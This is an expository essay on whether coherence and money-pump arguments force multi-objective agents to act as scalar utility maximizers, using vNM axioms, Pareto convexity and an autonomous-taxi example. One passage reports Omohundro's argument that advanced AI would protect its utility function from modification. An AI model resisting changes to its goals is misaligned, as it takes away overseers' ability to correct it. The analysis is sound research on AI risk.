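# Do coherence arguments turn multi-objective agents into scalar utility maximizers?

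## What would it mean for a multi-objective agent to behave like a scalar utility maximizer?

A multi-objective agent is a human or artificial decision-maker that pursues several goals and keeps a separate score for each. A scalar utility maximizer assigns each possible outcome a single number (a scalar), called its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Economists have long treated this model as the standard account of rational choice, and much of the thinking about future AI systems borrows it.

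According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices can't be modeled as maximizing a single score will, in some situations, give up something it values and get nothing back. Capable agents presumably avoid such losses. If so, an agent that started with several goals would end up acting as though it were maximizing one score, whatever its designers intended. People who use the phrase "acting as though" here can mean at least three different things.

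### An agent with several rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) describes an autonomous taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university. Its designers want it to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose that after every action the taxi's software receives a vector reward, a list of three numbers that score the action on safety, timeliness and energy use, in that order. Accelerating through a yellow light might earn (−5, 2, −1) because it is unsafe, saves time and wastes a little energy.

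Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, lay out the vocabulary for such problems. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards.) At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one component per objective. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is everything the agent collects over one run, objective by objective:

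$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{r}_{k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. For a task with a fixed end, $\gamma$ can equal 1, which makes the return a plain sum. The same policy produces different returns on different days because traffic varies and the policy may involve chance. Its expected return, $\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi]$, is the average of these returns and is also a vector.

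With one reward, any two policies fall into order: the one with the higher expected return is better, or they tie. Vectors don't give that for free. One case is easy. A policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i$$

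Nobody who cares about all the objectives would want a dominated policy. But if one policy is safer and the other is faster, neither dominates, so choosing between them requires a further criterion.

The scalar is usually a weighted sum of the objectives. Each objective gets a positive weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and policies are ranked by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi$. The weights act as exchange rates. If safety has weight 0.6 and timeliness 0.3, then a unit of safety is worth two units of timeliness, on every road and at every hour. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers commonly arrive at such a formula by choosing some numbers, training the system, looking at what it does, then changing the numbers and training again. Hayes and colleagues dislike this practice, partly because it leaves engineers guessing at trade-offs that belong to the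 people who have to live with the results.

Two objectives and three options are enough for most of what follows. Let the first number measure timeliness and the second energy saved:

$$X = (4, 0), \qquad Y = (0, 4), \qquad Z = (1, 1)$$

X is a fast ride that uses a lot of energy, Y is a slow ride that uses little, and Z does a little for each objective. No option dominates another, because each pair involves a tradeoff. X beats Z by three on timeliness and loses by one on energy. Y beats Z by three on energy and loses by one on timeliness. X beats Y by four on timeliness and loses by four on energy.

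### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The one-score model owes much of its standing to a theorem about preferences over lotteries by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Nearly every real choice is a lottery. For example, taking the taxi might mean a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of sitting in a jam.

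The notation $A \succsim B$ means that the agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, $A \succ B$ means that it strictly prefers A, and $A \sim B$ means that it is indifferent. The compound lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms are four conditions on the agent's preferences.

1. Completeness: for any A and B, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. The agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a verdict; having no verdict does not.
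2. Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. Preferences don't run in circles.
3. Independence: for any A, B, C and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves the preference alone. Someone who likes apples better than bananas should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
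4. Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some $p$ between 0 and 1, $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle.

Continuity is a substantive assumption. Suppose the taxi strictly prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and arriving on time to crashing. Continuity then implies that at some probability of crashing, the taxi is indifferent between a certain on-time arrival and a gamble between arriving early and crashing. At any lower probability of crashing, it prefers the gamble.

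The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, with one number for each outcome, such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A[u]$ is the average of $u$ over the outcomes of A, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale: $au + b$, with $a$ positive, works just as well as $u$.

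An agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it has a utility function of this kind, so an agent that violates even one axiom has none. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given person, company or trained network satisfies the axioms. It also doesn't involve trades, losses or opponents, so showing that an agent that violates an axiom will lose something takes further arguments. Most of these concern money pumps, which are series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it with less than it could have kept.

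The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes a system that computes with explicit internal probabilities and utilities from one that merely acts as if it did. He uses the second, weaker reading because an outside observer needs no more than that to predict behavior.

The theorem also puts almost no limit on the shape of $u$. For the taxi, $u$ could be a weighted sum of the returns, their product, or the smaller of them. The axioms allow $u(X) = 4$ and $u(Z) = 1$ just as they allow $u(X) = 0$ and $u(Z) = 1$. So saying that a multi-objective agent has a utility function is a much weaker claim than saying that it has fixed weights on its objectives.

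### Three senses of "collapse"

When people say that several objectives collapse into one, they may have any of three representations in mind.

| Representation | What the single number belongs to | What the agent acts as if it maximized |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight | the expected returns, combined with the same weights everywhere | $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi$ |
| Scalar-reward | each step | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{k+1}\right]$ |
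| Scalar-utility | each whole outcome or history | $\mathbb{E}[u(h)]$ |

In the scalar-reward case, the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. If it could also depend on earlier events, the middle row would be equivalent to the bottom one, for a reason given below.

A fixed-weight representation always yields a scalar-reward one. Averages and sums can trade places with a weighted sum, so

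$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k\, (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right]$$

If the agent instead receives the single reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ at each step, it will rank policies exactly as before. A scalar-reward representation also gives a scalar-utility representation, in which the utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

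Neither step works in reverse, as one utility function shows. Suppose the taxi's operator judges every run by its worse score, so that $u = \min(G_1, G_2)$. This is reasonable if the operator thinks a run that fails badly on either count is a failure.

Suppose the taxi chooses once among X, Y and Z. The smaller number is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z, so it picks Z. A scalar reward of 0 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z reproduces this choice. The match extends to policies that randomize, since each is then worth its probability of choosing Z. But no fixed, nonnegative weights make Z score highest. If the weights sum to 1, Z scores $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, X scores $4w_1$ and Y scores $4w_2$. One of the weights is at least a half, so X or Y scores at least 2. Z would score highest only if both weights were negative, and the agent would then be trying to be late and to waste fuel.

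Now suppose the taxi chooses twice between X, which returns (4, 0), and Y, which returns (0, 4), and is in the same state at the second choice whichever it took first. Taking X twice gives a total of (8, 0), taking Y twice gives (0, 8), and taking one of each gives (4, 4). Under the smaller-return rule, these are worth 0, 0 and 4, so the taxi should take Y after X and X after Y. No Markov reward can produce both preferences. For "X, then Y" to beat "X, then X", Y must have a higher reward than X at the second step, but for "Y, then X" to beat "Y, then Y", X must have the higher reward at that step. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor. The agent still has a utility function over whole runs, so it satisfies all four vNM axioms.

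Bowling and colleagues discuss a puzzle with the same structure, which Abel and colleagues published in 2021. Its task has two states, and the only acceptable policies take a different action in each. Bowling and colleagues' main result explains why no Markov reward fits such cases. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom in addition to the four vNM axioms. Roughly, putting the same step before two histories must either leave the difference in their values unchanged or shrink it by some factor. The smaller-return taxi violates this axiom. A single X and a single Y are both worth 0, but putting an X before each makes them worth 0 and 4, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 4.

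They also point out a simple way around the problem, which is to let the reward for a step $t$ depend on the entire history $h$ before it. The reward can then be $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the change in utility from that step. These changes add up to the utility of the full run, so every utility function has a reward of this kind. But either the agent or whoever gives it the reward has to remember everything that has happened.

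### The coherence argument

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, brought this body of theory into discussions of AI risk. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems which repeatedly improve themselves will converge on an architecture taken from von Neumann's work in microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that such systems will also tend to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions, and protect those functions from modification. He based his argument for expected utility on vulnerabilities, by which he meant ways of losing resources for no benefit, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms.

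The best-known popular version came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes Alice, who owns 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples than she started with. No single relative value of apples and oranges makes sense of all her trades. Yudkowsky's general lesson is that an agent that isn't throwing away things it wants must look, from outside, as if it gave consistent relative values to all of them. In a footnote, he calls his examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and says that they are not proofs.

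Bales puts the reasoning into premises, crediting Omohundro and Yudkowsky as its inspiration. In slightly different words:

1. For each of the four vNM axioms, an agent that violates it is open to some series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such trades. Developers will put great effort into making them competent, and an agent that anyone can drain of resources isn't competent.
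3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the four axioms.
4. By the vNM theorem, they will therefore behave as if they maximized expected utility.

Bales adds a further premise, that knowing this would help anyone predict what the systems will do. The argument is valid without that premise but would be of little use. Bales presents the argument in order to criticize it, and concludes that it fails in this form. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace gives a more cautious version, which claims only that avoidable losses create some pressure toward coherence, possibly so weak that it often makes no difference.

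Line 4 establishes a scalar-utility representation, the weakest of the three. Alice's story suggests a fixed-weight representation, because she trades oranges for apples at a fixed rate, but a trader can avoid losses without a fixed exchange rate. Suppose someone cares only about the size of the smaller pile. They will gladly swap an apple for an orange when they have 3 apples and 1 orange, but refuse the same swap when they have 1 apple and 3 oranges. Their choices still fit a single utility function, and someone who only accepts trades that increase one number can't end up back where they started and poorer.

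The argument is appealing because it would let us predict the behavior of machines that don't exist yet, without knowing how they work, from the bare assumption that they are good at what they do. For a multi-objective agent, the prediction depends heavily on the sense of collapse. If designers give a taxi a separate safety score so that it won't trade safety for speed, a fixed-weight collapse would completely defeat that purpose, because the taxi would trade one for the other at the same rate in a school zone as on an empty motorway. Under a scalar-utility collapse, continuity would still make the taxi accept some small risk of a crash for an early arrival, but the time saving it required for a given loss of safety could vary with circumstances, or rise steeply as safety got worse. If whole histories count as outcomes, the prediction may have almost no content, since any behavior fits some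 utility function over histories.

Four kinds of multi-objective agent look like exceptions to the argument, or to one of the stronger conclusions that people draw from it.

- An agent may leave some trade-offs undecided, neither preferring X to Y nor Y to X nor being indifferent between them, which violates completeness.
- An agent may rank its objectives in strict order, so that no amount of punctuality makes up for any loss of safety; this violates continuity, and Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on a theorem of Hausner's from 1954 by which an agent that keeps the other three axioms has a list of utilities, compared in order of priority, in place of a single one.
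- An agent may average its returns first and apply a utility function afterwards, so that a coin flip between X and Y counts as (2, 2) and beats Z even though every actual flip ends in (4, 0) or (0, 4), and this violates independence.
- An agent may apply a nonlinear utility to the total return of each run, as the smaller-return taxi does, and then it satisfies all four axioms but may have to remember what it has already collected in order to choose well.

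## How do money-pump arguments work, and what do they assume?

The coherence argument's first premise is that violating a vNM axiom exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. This premise usually rests on money-pump arguments, the simplest of which concerns cyclic preferences.

### The pump against cyclic preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells an example from the 1950s. A university dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares about both rank and salary. She chooses by rank when two salaries differ by $500 and by salary when they differ by $1,000. So she prefers the full post to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full post.

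She starts with the full post. The dean offers to swap it for the assistant post if she pays him $20, and she does. For another $20 he offers her the associate post, which she likes better, and she pays again. For a third $20 he offers her the full post. She pays, and now has the post she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

Multi-objective agents can end up with such circles by following ordinary rules. One rule, which May published in 1954 and Gustafsson mentions, is to prefer whichever option is better on at least two of three criteria. Suppose the taxi applies this rule to three routes that score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on safety, timeliness and energy. The first route beats the second on safety and timeliness, the second beats the third on safety and energy, and the third beats the first on timeliness and energy. Fixed weights could never produce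 this circle, because they would give each route a single total, and a ranking by totals can't be circular.

### Three ways of choosing over time

The candidate loses her $60 because she chooses myopically, treating each decision as if it were the only one she would ever make. Gustafsson finds a pump weak if it works only on myopic agents, since losing to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. In his view, a convincing pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole sequence of offers in advance.

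An agent with that knowledge can use backward induction. It works out what it would choose at the last decision, uses that prediction to work out its choice at the decision before, and continues back to the first. It can instead use resolute choice, which *Money-Pump Arguments* defines as following an adopted plan even where the agent would have chosen differently without it.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) simplifies the scheme so that only the last swap costs money. Suppose the candidate still prefers the full post minus $20 to the associate post, and prefers the assistant post to the full post minus $20. The dean offers to swap her full post for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, then the associate post plus $20 for the full post. If she refuses an offer, the dealings end.

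A myopic candidate accepts all three offers and pays $20 to end up where she began. A candidate who uses backward induction sees that she would accept the last offer. If she accepted the second, she would therefore end up with the full post minus $20, which she likes less than the assistant post, so she would refuse it. Accepting the first offer would then leave her with the assistant post, which she prefers to the full post, so she makes that one free swap and stops. A resolute candidate can plan to refuse all three offers, and then she keeps the full post and pays nothing.

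So foresight defeats the simple pump. The dean can still get his $20 from a candidate who uses backward induction, though, by asking for the money first. He now makes these offers, and ends the dealings as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full post.
2. Swap the full post for the associate post, for free.
3. Swap the full post for the assistant post, for free.

She would take the assistant post at the third offer. Her real choice at the second offer is therefore between the associate post and the assistant post, and she would take the associate post. Her real choice at the first offer is then between the full post minus $20 and the associate post, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the full post without paying by refusing all three offers.

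A myopic candidate does fine here. She sees no point in giving money away, refuses the associate post because she prefers the full one, and accepts the assistant post.

| Way of choosing | Dean asks for money last | Dean asks for money first |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | full post, minus $20 | assistant post |
| Backward induction | assistant post | full post, minus $20 |
| Resolute, with a plan to refuse everything | full post | full post |

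Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, had already described a pump that works against an agent with foresight, in which the exploiter keeps repeating the offers that the agent refuses. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think this older scheme is weaker because the agent has to predict what it would do at points that it could reach only by choosing irrationally. An agent that has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt that its next choice will be rational.

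In the newer scheme, the candidate needs to trust herself only as long as she has made no mistakes. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. She then reaches the second offer still trusting herself. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would go on to take the assistant post. But she prefers the associate post she would have just turned down, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and she would take the associate post instead. She likes that less than the full post minus $20, so refusing the first offer wasn't rational either.

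The loss can also be large. If a one-cent difference would not change any of her preferences, the dean can extend the scheme to about a hundred million possible offers, and she will pay him over $1,000,000 at the first one.

### From one pump to four axioms

Gustafsson uses the same method for the rest of expected utility theory. He takes preferences that violate an axiom and adds a cost small enough to leave the relevant preferences in place. He then looks for a sequence of offers, all known in advance, in which backward induction leads the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. From such a sequence, he concludes that the preferences are irrational. By his own account, he finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity.

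The money-pump argument for completeness assumes none of the other axioms. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all three. If the argument for completeness fails, most of the others rest on an unsupported premise. The money pump against cyclic preferences would still work, as would one for a weaker form of independence. This weaker form rules out preferring A to B while preferring the mixture that contains B to the matching mixture that contains A.

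The four kinds of agent that looked like exceptions can all have preferences without cycles. So even a perfect argument against cyclic preferences doesn't rule out any of them, and ruling out each kind takes a separate argument.

### What a pump needs

The most important assumptions are that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, that options it has already passed up make no difference to what it should choose now, that someone could at least in principle make the offers, and that the agent cares about what it loses.

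The assumption that preferences are stable is the least troublesome. A candidate who stopped preferring the assistant post to the full post halfway through would avoid the dean's money pump. Gustafsson answers that she would have done so by giving up the preferences he was criticizing. The same answer applies to AI systems, since a system that drops its cyclic preferences whenever they would lead to a loss is doing what the coherence argument predicts.

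The assumption that past options don't matter is much more disputed. Gustafsson calls it decision-tree separability, which means that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The resolute candidate violates this assumption when the dean offers her the assistant post. She prefers it to the full post at that point, but refuses it because of a plan she made earlier.

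In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a user of the forum LessWrong objects that separability amounts to assuming an agent with no memory. The user writes that the obvious defense against being pumped is to look over the whole decision tree, pick an ending in which you haven't been pumped, and stick to that plan. One reply grants that the setting is unrealistic but says there is no richer theory that everyone accepts. Another treats the memoryless case as a toy problem that helps in deciding whether to model a system as having a preference ordering. "No memory" is a slight overstatement, because the agent can remember every offer it has turned down but can't treat that memory as a reason for choosing differently.

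Gustafsson rejects all six versions of resolute choice that he examines. If the candidate keeps to her plan although, all things considered, she would rather drop it, she acts against her own preferences, which he considers irrational. If she has made herself unable to drop it, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast, then she had an option that wasn't among the dean's offers, and the dean could attach a cost to it. If she simply wants to honor her plans, he asks why, since having made a plan is no reason to carry it out. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to actions one at a time.

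These replies may well be right about rationality. But the coherence argument about AI has to predict how systems will behave, and engineers who want a system to keep to its plans don't have to settle whether doing so is rational. If such a system knows the offers in advance, it can keep both its money and its cyclic preferences. Its choices between pairs of contracts offered on their own would still be cyclic, so no utility function over contracts would fit them. Resolute choice is therefore a much more serious problem for the argument about machines than for Gustafsson's argument about rational people.

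A plan, however, protects an agent only against offers it foresaw. Gustafsson can set aside losses to a better-informed exploiter because they don't reveal irrationality, but a company whose software is exploited this way still loses money. An agent that accepts only swaps that raise a single number is safe from pumps even when it didn't foresee the offers. This advantage of having a utility function is largest where surprises are common.

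The exploiter can be imaginary. Gustafsson doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean, or even that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. He needs only the possibility, because he holds that whether you are rational can't depend on which situations you happen to face. That principle can't support a prediction about AI systems. Developers have a reason to remove a cycle if it causes them losses often enough to notice, but it causes none if nobody ever offers the options in the right order.

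The loss doesn't have to involve money. Gustafsson says there is nothing irrational about freely losing money if you don't prefer having more of it, and the taxi could lose a little energy instead. But an agent might deny that it has lost anything. It could count "the full post minus $20, when I could have had it for free" as a separate outcome and rank it below the associate post. Gustafsson answers by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it does here. Without some such limit, he points out, any sequence of choices would be compatible with his requirements. The same freedom to distinguish outcomes lets any behavior fit some utility function over histories. A defender of coherence arguments can't deny that freedom to the cyclic agent and then use it to find a utility function for everyone else.

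Gustafsson also has to say which losses count, because even an expected-utility maximizer must sometimes forgo a sure gain. For example, an exploiter could offer more and more money in an endless series of trades but take it all back, plus an extra charge, from anyone who never stops. Wherever an agent stops, it could have had more by continuing a little longer. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation, in which the agent pays for what it could have kept, and argues that a maximizer with foresight avoids this even in endless series.

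### Is there a coherence theorem?

People who apply money-pump arguments to AI often write as if a theorem had shown that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. He examined the results that people usually cite and found that none of them shows this.

Most of the theorems cited in coherence arguments are representation theorems, such as the vNM theorem and Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Neither shows that violating its axioms leads to losses, so neither gives an agent that violates them a reason to start satisfying them. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

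Money-pump arguments connect violations of coherence axioms with losses. According to Thornley, they do so only by making substantive assumptions that may be false of a given agent, and he thinks one of these assumptions is false in the money pump for completeness.

He slightly overstates the contrast between theorems and arguments. A money-pump argument becomes a theorem if all its assumptions are stated as hypotheses, and Gustafsson comes close to doing this by listing his principles after each argument. But the theorem would apply only to agents that met those hypotheses, including separability, and proving it wouldn't make a trained system any more likely to meet them.

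Several commenters replied that they had meant something looser by "coherence theorem", such as any theorem that bears on whether an agent is coherent. Many theorems fit that description, and Thornley doesn't object to the usage, but he answers that they can't support the premise that incoherent agents lose. Another reply was that leaving out the words "if its preferences are complete and transitive" is a harmless slip. But some people doubt those two conditions, which are half of what the coherence argument sets out to establish. One critic who rejects other parts of Thornley's case agrees that the classic theorems start from properties that powerful agents don't obviously have.

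Thornley is therefore right about the premise, and the disagreement over the phrase matters little. Someone who expects a multi-objective agent to end up with a utility function can't rely on a theorem alone. They have to defend a money pump for each axiom the agent violates, along with the pump's assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley's point doesn't show that future systems will lack utility functions. He says that systems trained in standard ways might have them for other reasons, and that systems without them could still be dangerous.

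### Dutch books

Discussions of coherence often mention Dutch books alongside money pumps. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1 whether or not it rains. Gustafsson treats Dutch-book arguments as money-pump arguments for a different conclusion, namely that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Versions that spread the bets over time are meant to show how those beliefs should change with new evidence.

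Rabinowicz compares his money pump with a Dutch book against people who violate Reflection, a principle that roughly requires today's beliefs to match the beliefs one expects to hold later. The Dutch book works only if the bookmaker is persistent, like the exploiter in his pump. He uses the comparison to question whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's probabilities, but the main issue for a multi-objective agent is how it trades one objective against another. They could require the taxi's probabilities for a traffic jam and for a clear road to add up to 1, but they don't constrain how much safety it should give up to arrive five minutes earlier, or whether it should have an answer to that question. A taxi with flawless probabilities could still leave the trade-off undecided or refuse to trade any safety for time.

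## Does Pareto efficiency force an agent to act on fixed weights?

Money-pump arguments depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses over time. Another argument for collapse assumes only that the agent never chooses a Pareto-dominated policy, and it leads to a fixed-weight representation, the strongest of the three. Within a single environment, the argument works for any agent that judges policies by their expected returns. It doesn't show that the agent would use the same weights in another environment, and it doesn't apply to an agent that cares how each run turns out.

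### The convexity argument

Suppose the taxi can follow policy $\pi$ or policy $\pi'$. It can also toss a biased coin before it sets out, then follow $\pi$ for the whole run with probability $p$ and $\pi'$ otherwise. The expected return of this mixture is the matching average:

$$\mathbf{V} = p\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi} + (1-p)\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

Each policy's expected returns can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis per objective, and the mixtures of two policies fill the straight line between their points. So the set of achievable expected returns is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

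Now take a Pareto-optimal policy $\pi^*$, meaning one that no available policy dominates. The points that beat it on every objective all lie outside the achievable set, and they form a convex set of their own. A flat surface always fits between two convex sets that don't overlap. With two objectives the surface is a line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. This one touches the achievable set at $\mathbf{V}^{\pi^*}$ and has the whole set on one side, so mathematicians call it a supporting hyperplane. All points on a flat surface share the same weighted sum, which means that there are weights $\mathbf{w}$ with

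$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi^*} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \quad \text{for every available policy } \pi$$

No weight can be negative. If one were, a large enough improvement on its objective would lower the weighted sum and put a better point on the wrong side of the surface.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call this result the Polytope Lemma, because the achievable set in their setting is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. They state it as an equivalence, so that maximizing a weighted sum also guarantees Pareto optimality. That direction can fail when an objective has zero weight. An agent with all its weight on timeliness is indifferent between (4, 0) and (4, 1), so it could pick (4, 0), which is dominated. Positive weights on every objective prevent this. The coherence argument relies only on the other direction, that a Pareto-efficient agent maximizes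 some weighted sum, and that holds as stated.

The agent often doesn't need to randomize in advance. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) considers discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, where policies that randomize afresh in each state already yield a convex polytope. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also works with a convex polytope, for tasks that score a policy by its long-run average cost. But the agent must be able to randomize somehow. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which an agent must pick exactly one of several options, and no choice of weights finds all the Pareto-optimal ones.

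The same happens with the options X = (4, 0), Y = (0, 4) and Z = (1, 1). Without randomization, Z is Pareto-efficient, yet no nonnegative weights select it. An even mix of X and Y averages (2, 2), which dominates Z. So once the taxi can mix, Z is no longer efficient, and the lemma doesn't apply to it. If Z were (3, 3) instead, it would lie beyond the line from X to Y, and equal weights would select it.

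### An average that never happens

The smaller-return taxi, which judges each run by its worse score, would still choose Z, with good reason. Every run of the mix ends in (4, 0) or (0, 4). Suppose a zero for timeliness means that the passenger misses a flight, and a zero for energy means that the taxi runs out of charge on the way home. Then every run of the mix fails in one of these two ways, while Z never fails. By the taxi's own utility function, the mix is worth 0 and Z is worth 1, so the taxi gives up nothing it wants by choosing Z.

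The convexity argument therefore assumes that expected returns are all that matters about a policy. This is sometimes reasonable, for example when an operator with thousands of rides a year looks only at the annual totals. Alternating X and Y then averages two units of each objective per ride with no gamble, and choosing Z every time wastes half of what was available. Even an operator who judged the year by its worse total would reject Z. Whether Z is wasteful therefore depends on whether the operator's utility function applies to each ride or to the whole year.

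### Different environments, different weights

Even when only expected returns matter, the weights may not determine which efficient point an agent chooses. With X, Y and their mixtures available, the efficient points form the line from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Equal weights give every point on this line a score of 2, and any other weights select one of its ends. An agent that maximizes its lower expected return will choose (2, 2), but equal weights score X just as highly. Critch (2017) lists this among the limits of his approach in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of his work with Russell. He explains that weights pick out a face of the boundary, but they don't pick a point on it if the face is flat. He suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the boundary curves.

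A more serious problem appears when the environment changes. Suppose the taxi maximizes the product of its two returns, $a$ for timeliness and $b$ for energy saved, and can with certainty get any combination of the two that lies on a given line.

On a quiet day the available combinations satisfy $a + b = 8$. The product $a(8-a)$ is highest at $a = 4$, so the taxi chooses (4, 4). On a busy day each unit of timeliness takes twice as much energy, so the combinations satisfy $2a + b = 8$. The product $a(8-2a)$ is highest at $a = 2$, so the taxi chooses (2, 4). Both choices are efficient, and each maximizes a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. The weights must be 1:1 on the quiet day, since only equal weights make (4, 4) at least as good as every other combination on its line, and 2:1 in favor of timeliness on the busy day.

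The weights follow the slope of the utility function at the chosen point. For a smooth function $u(a,b)$ and a choice with something of each objective,

$$w_1 : w_2 = \frac{\partial u}{\partial a} : \frac{\partial u}{\partial b}$$

For the product this is $b : a$, which gives 4:4 on the quiet day and 4:2 on the busy one. The weights are a local exchange rate, which changes as the taxi gets more of one thing and less of the other.

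Weights inferred from the quiet day give a badly wrong prediction for the busy one. With equal weights, the best point on the line $2a + b = 8$ is (0, 8), which gives up timeliness altogether, but the taxi chooses (2, 4).

The convexity argument proves that each environment has some weights that fit, but a fixed-weight representation makes the much stronger claim that the same weights fit every environment. The same weights must fit both days if the agent has to commit to one policy covering them, with known odds of each. It then chooses from a single, larger convex set, and efficiency in that set requires a single pair of weights.

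### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about how a society should combine its members' preferences, and it does give one set of weights for a whole range of choices. As Danan (2022) summarizes it in *Partial Utilitarianism*, if individuals and society all satisfy expected utility theory, and society respects the preferences everyone shares, then society must rank risky alternatives by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

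The objectives take the place of the individuals. Each objective $i$ has a utility function $U_i$ over outcomes, and the agent satisfies the vNM axioms, so it has an overall utility function $U$. The Pareto condition then requires, among other things, the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that have the same expected utility on every objective.

The proof is short in outline. By the Pareto condition, the agent's expected utility depends only on the list $\mathbf{v}$ of expected utilities for the separate objectives, so we can write it as $F(\mathbf{v})$. By the vNM axioms, the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts, which means that

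$$F(p\mathbf{v} + (1-p)\mathbf{v}') = pF(\mathbf{v}) + (1-p)F(\mathbf{v}')$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this equation for all mixtures.

The weights apply to every lottery over the given outcomes, so they would have to cover both of the taxi's days. The product-maximizing taxi must therefore break one of Harsanyi's assumptions. A coin flip between X and Y gives each objective an expected return of 2, the same as a certain (2, 2). If the taxi applies the product to each run, the flip is worth 0 and the certain outcome is worth 4. The taxi then satisfies all the vNM axioms but violates the Pareto condition. If it applies the product to expected returns, both options are worth 4, which respects the Pareto condition. But the taxi then prefers the flip to both X and Y, which violates independence. A taxi with strict priorities among expected returns satisfies the Pareto condition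 and independence but violates continuity.

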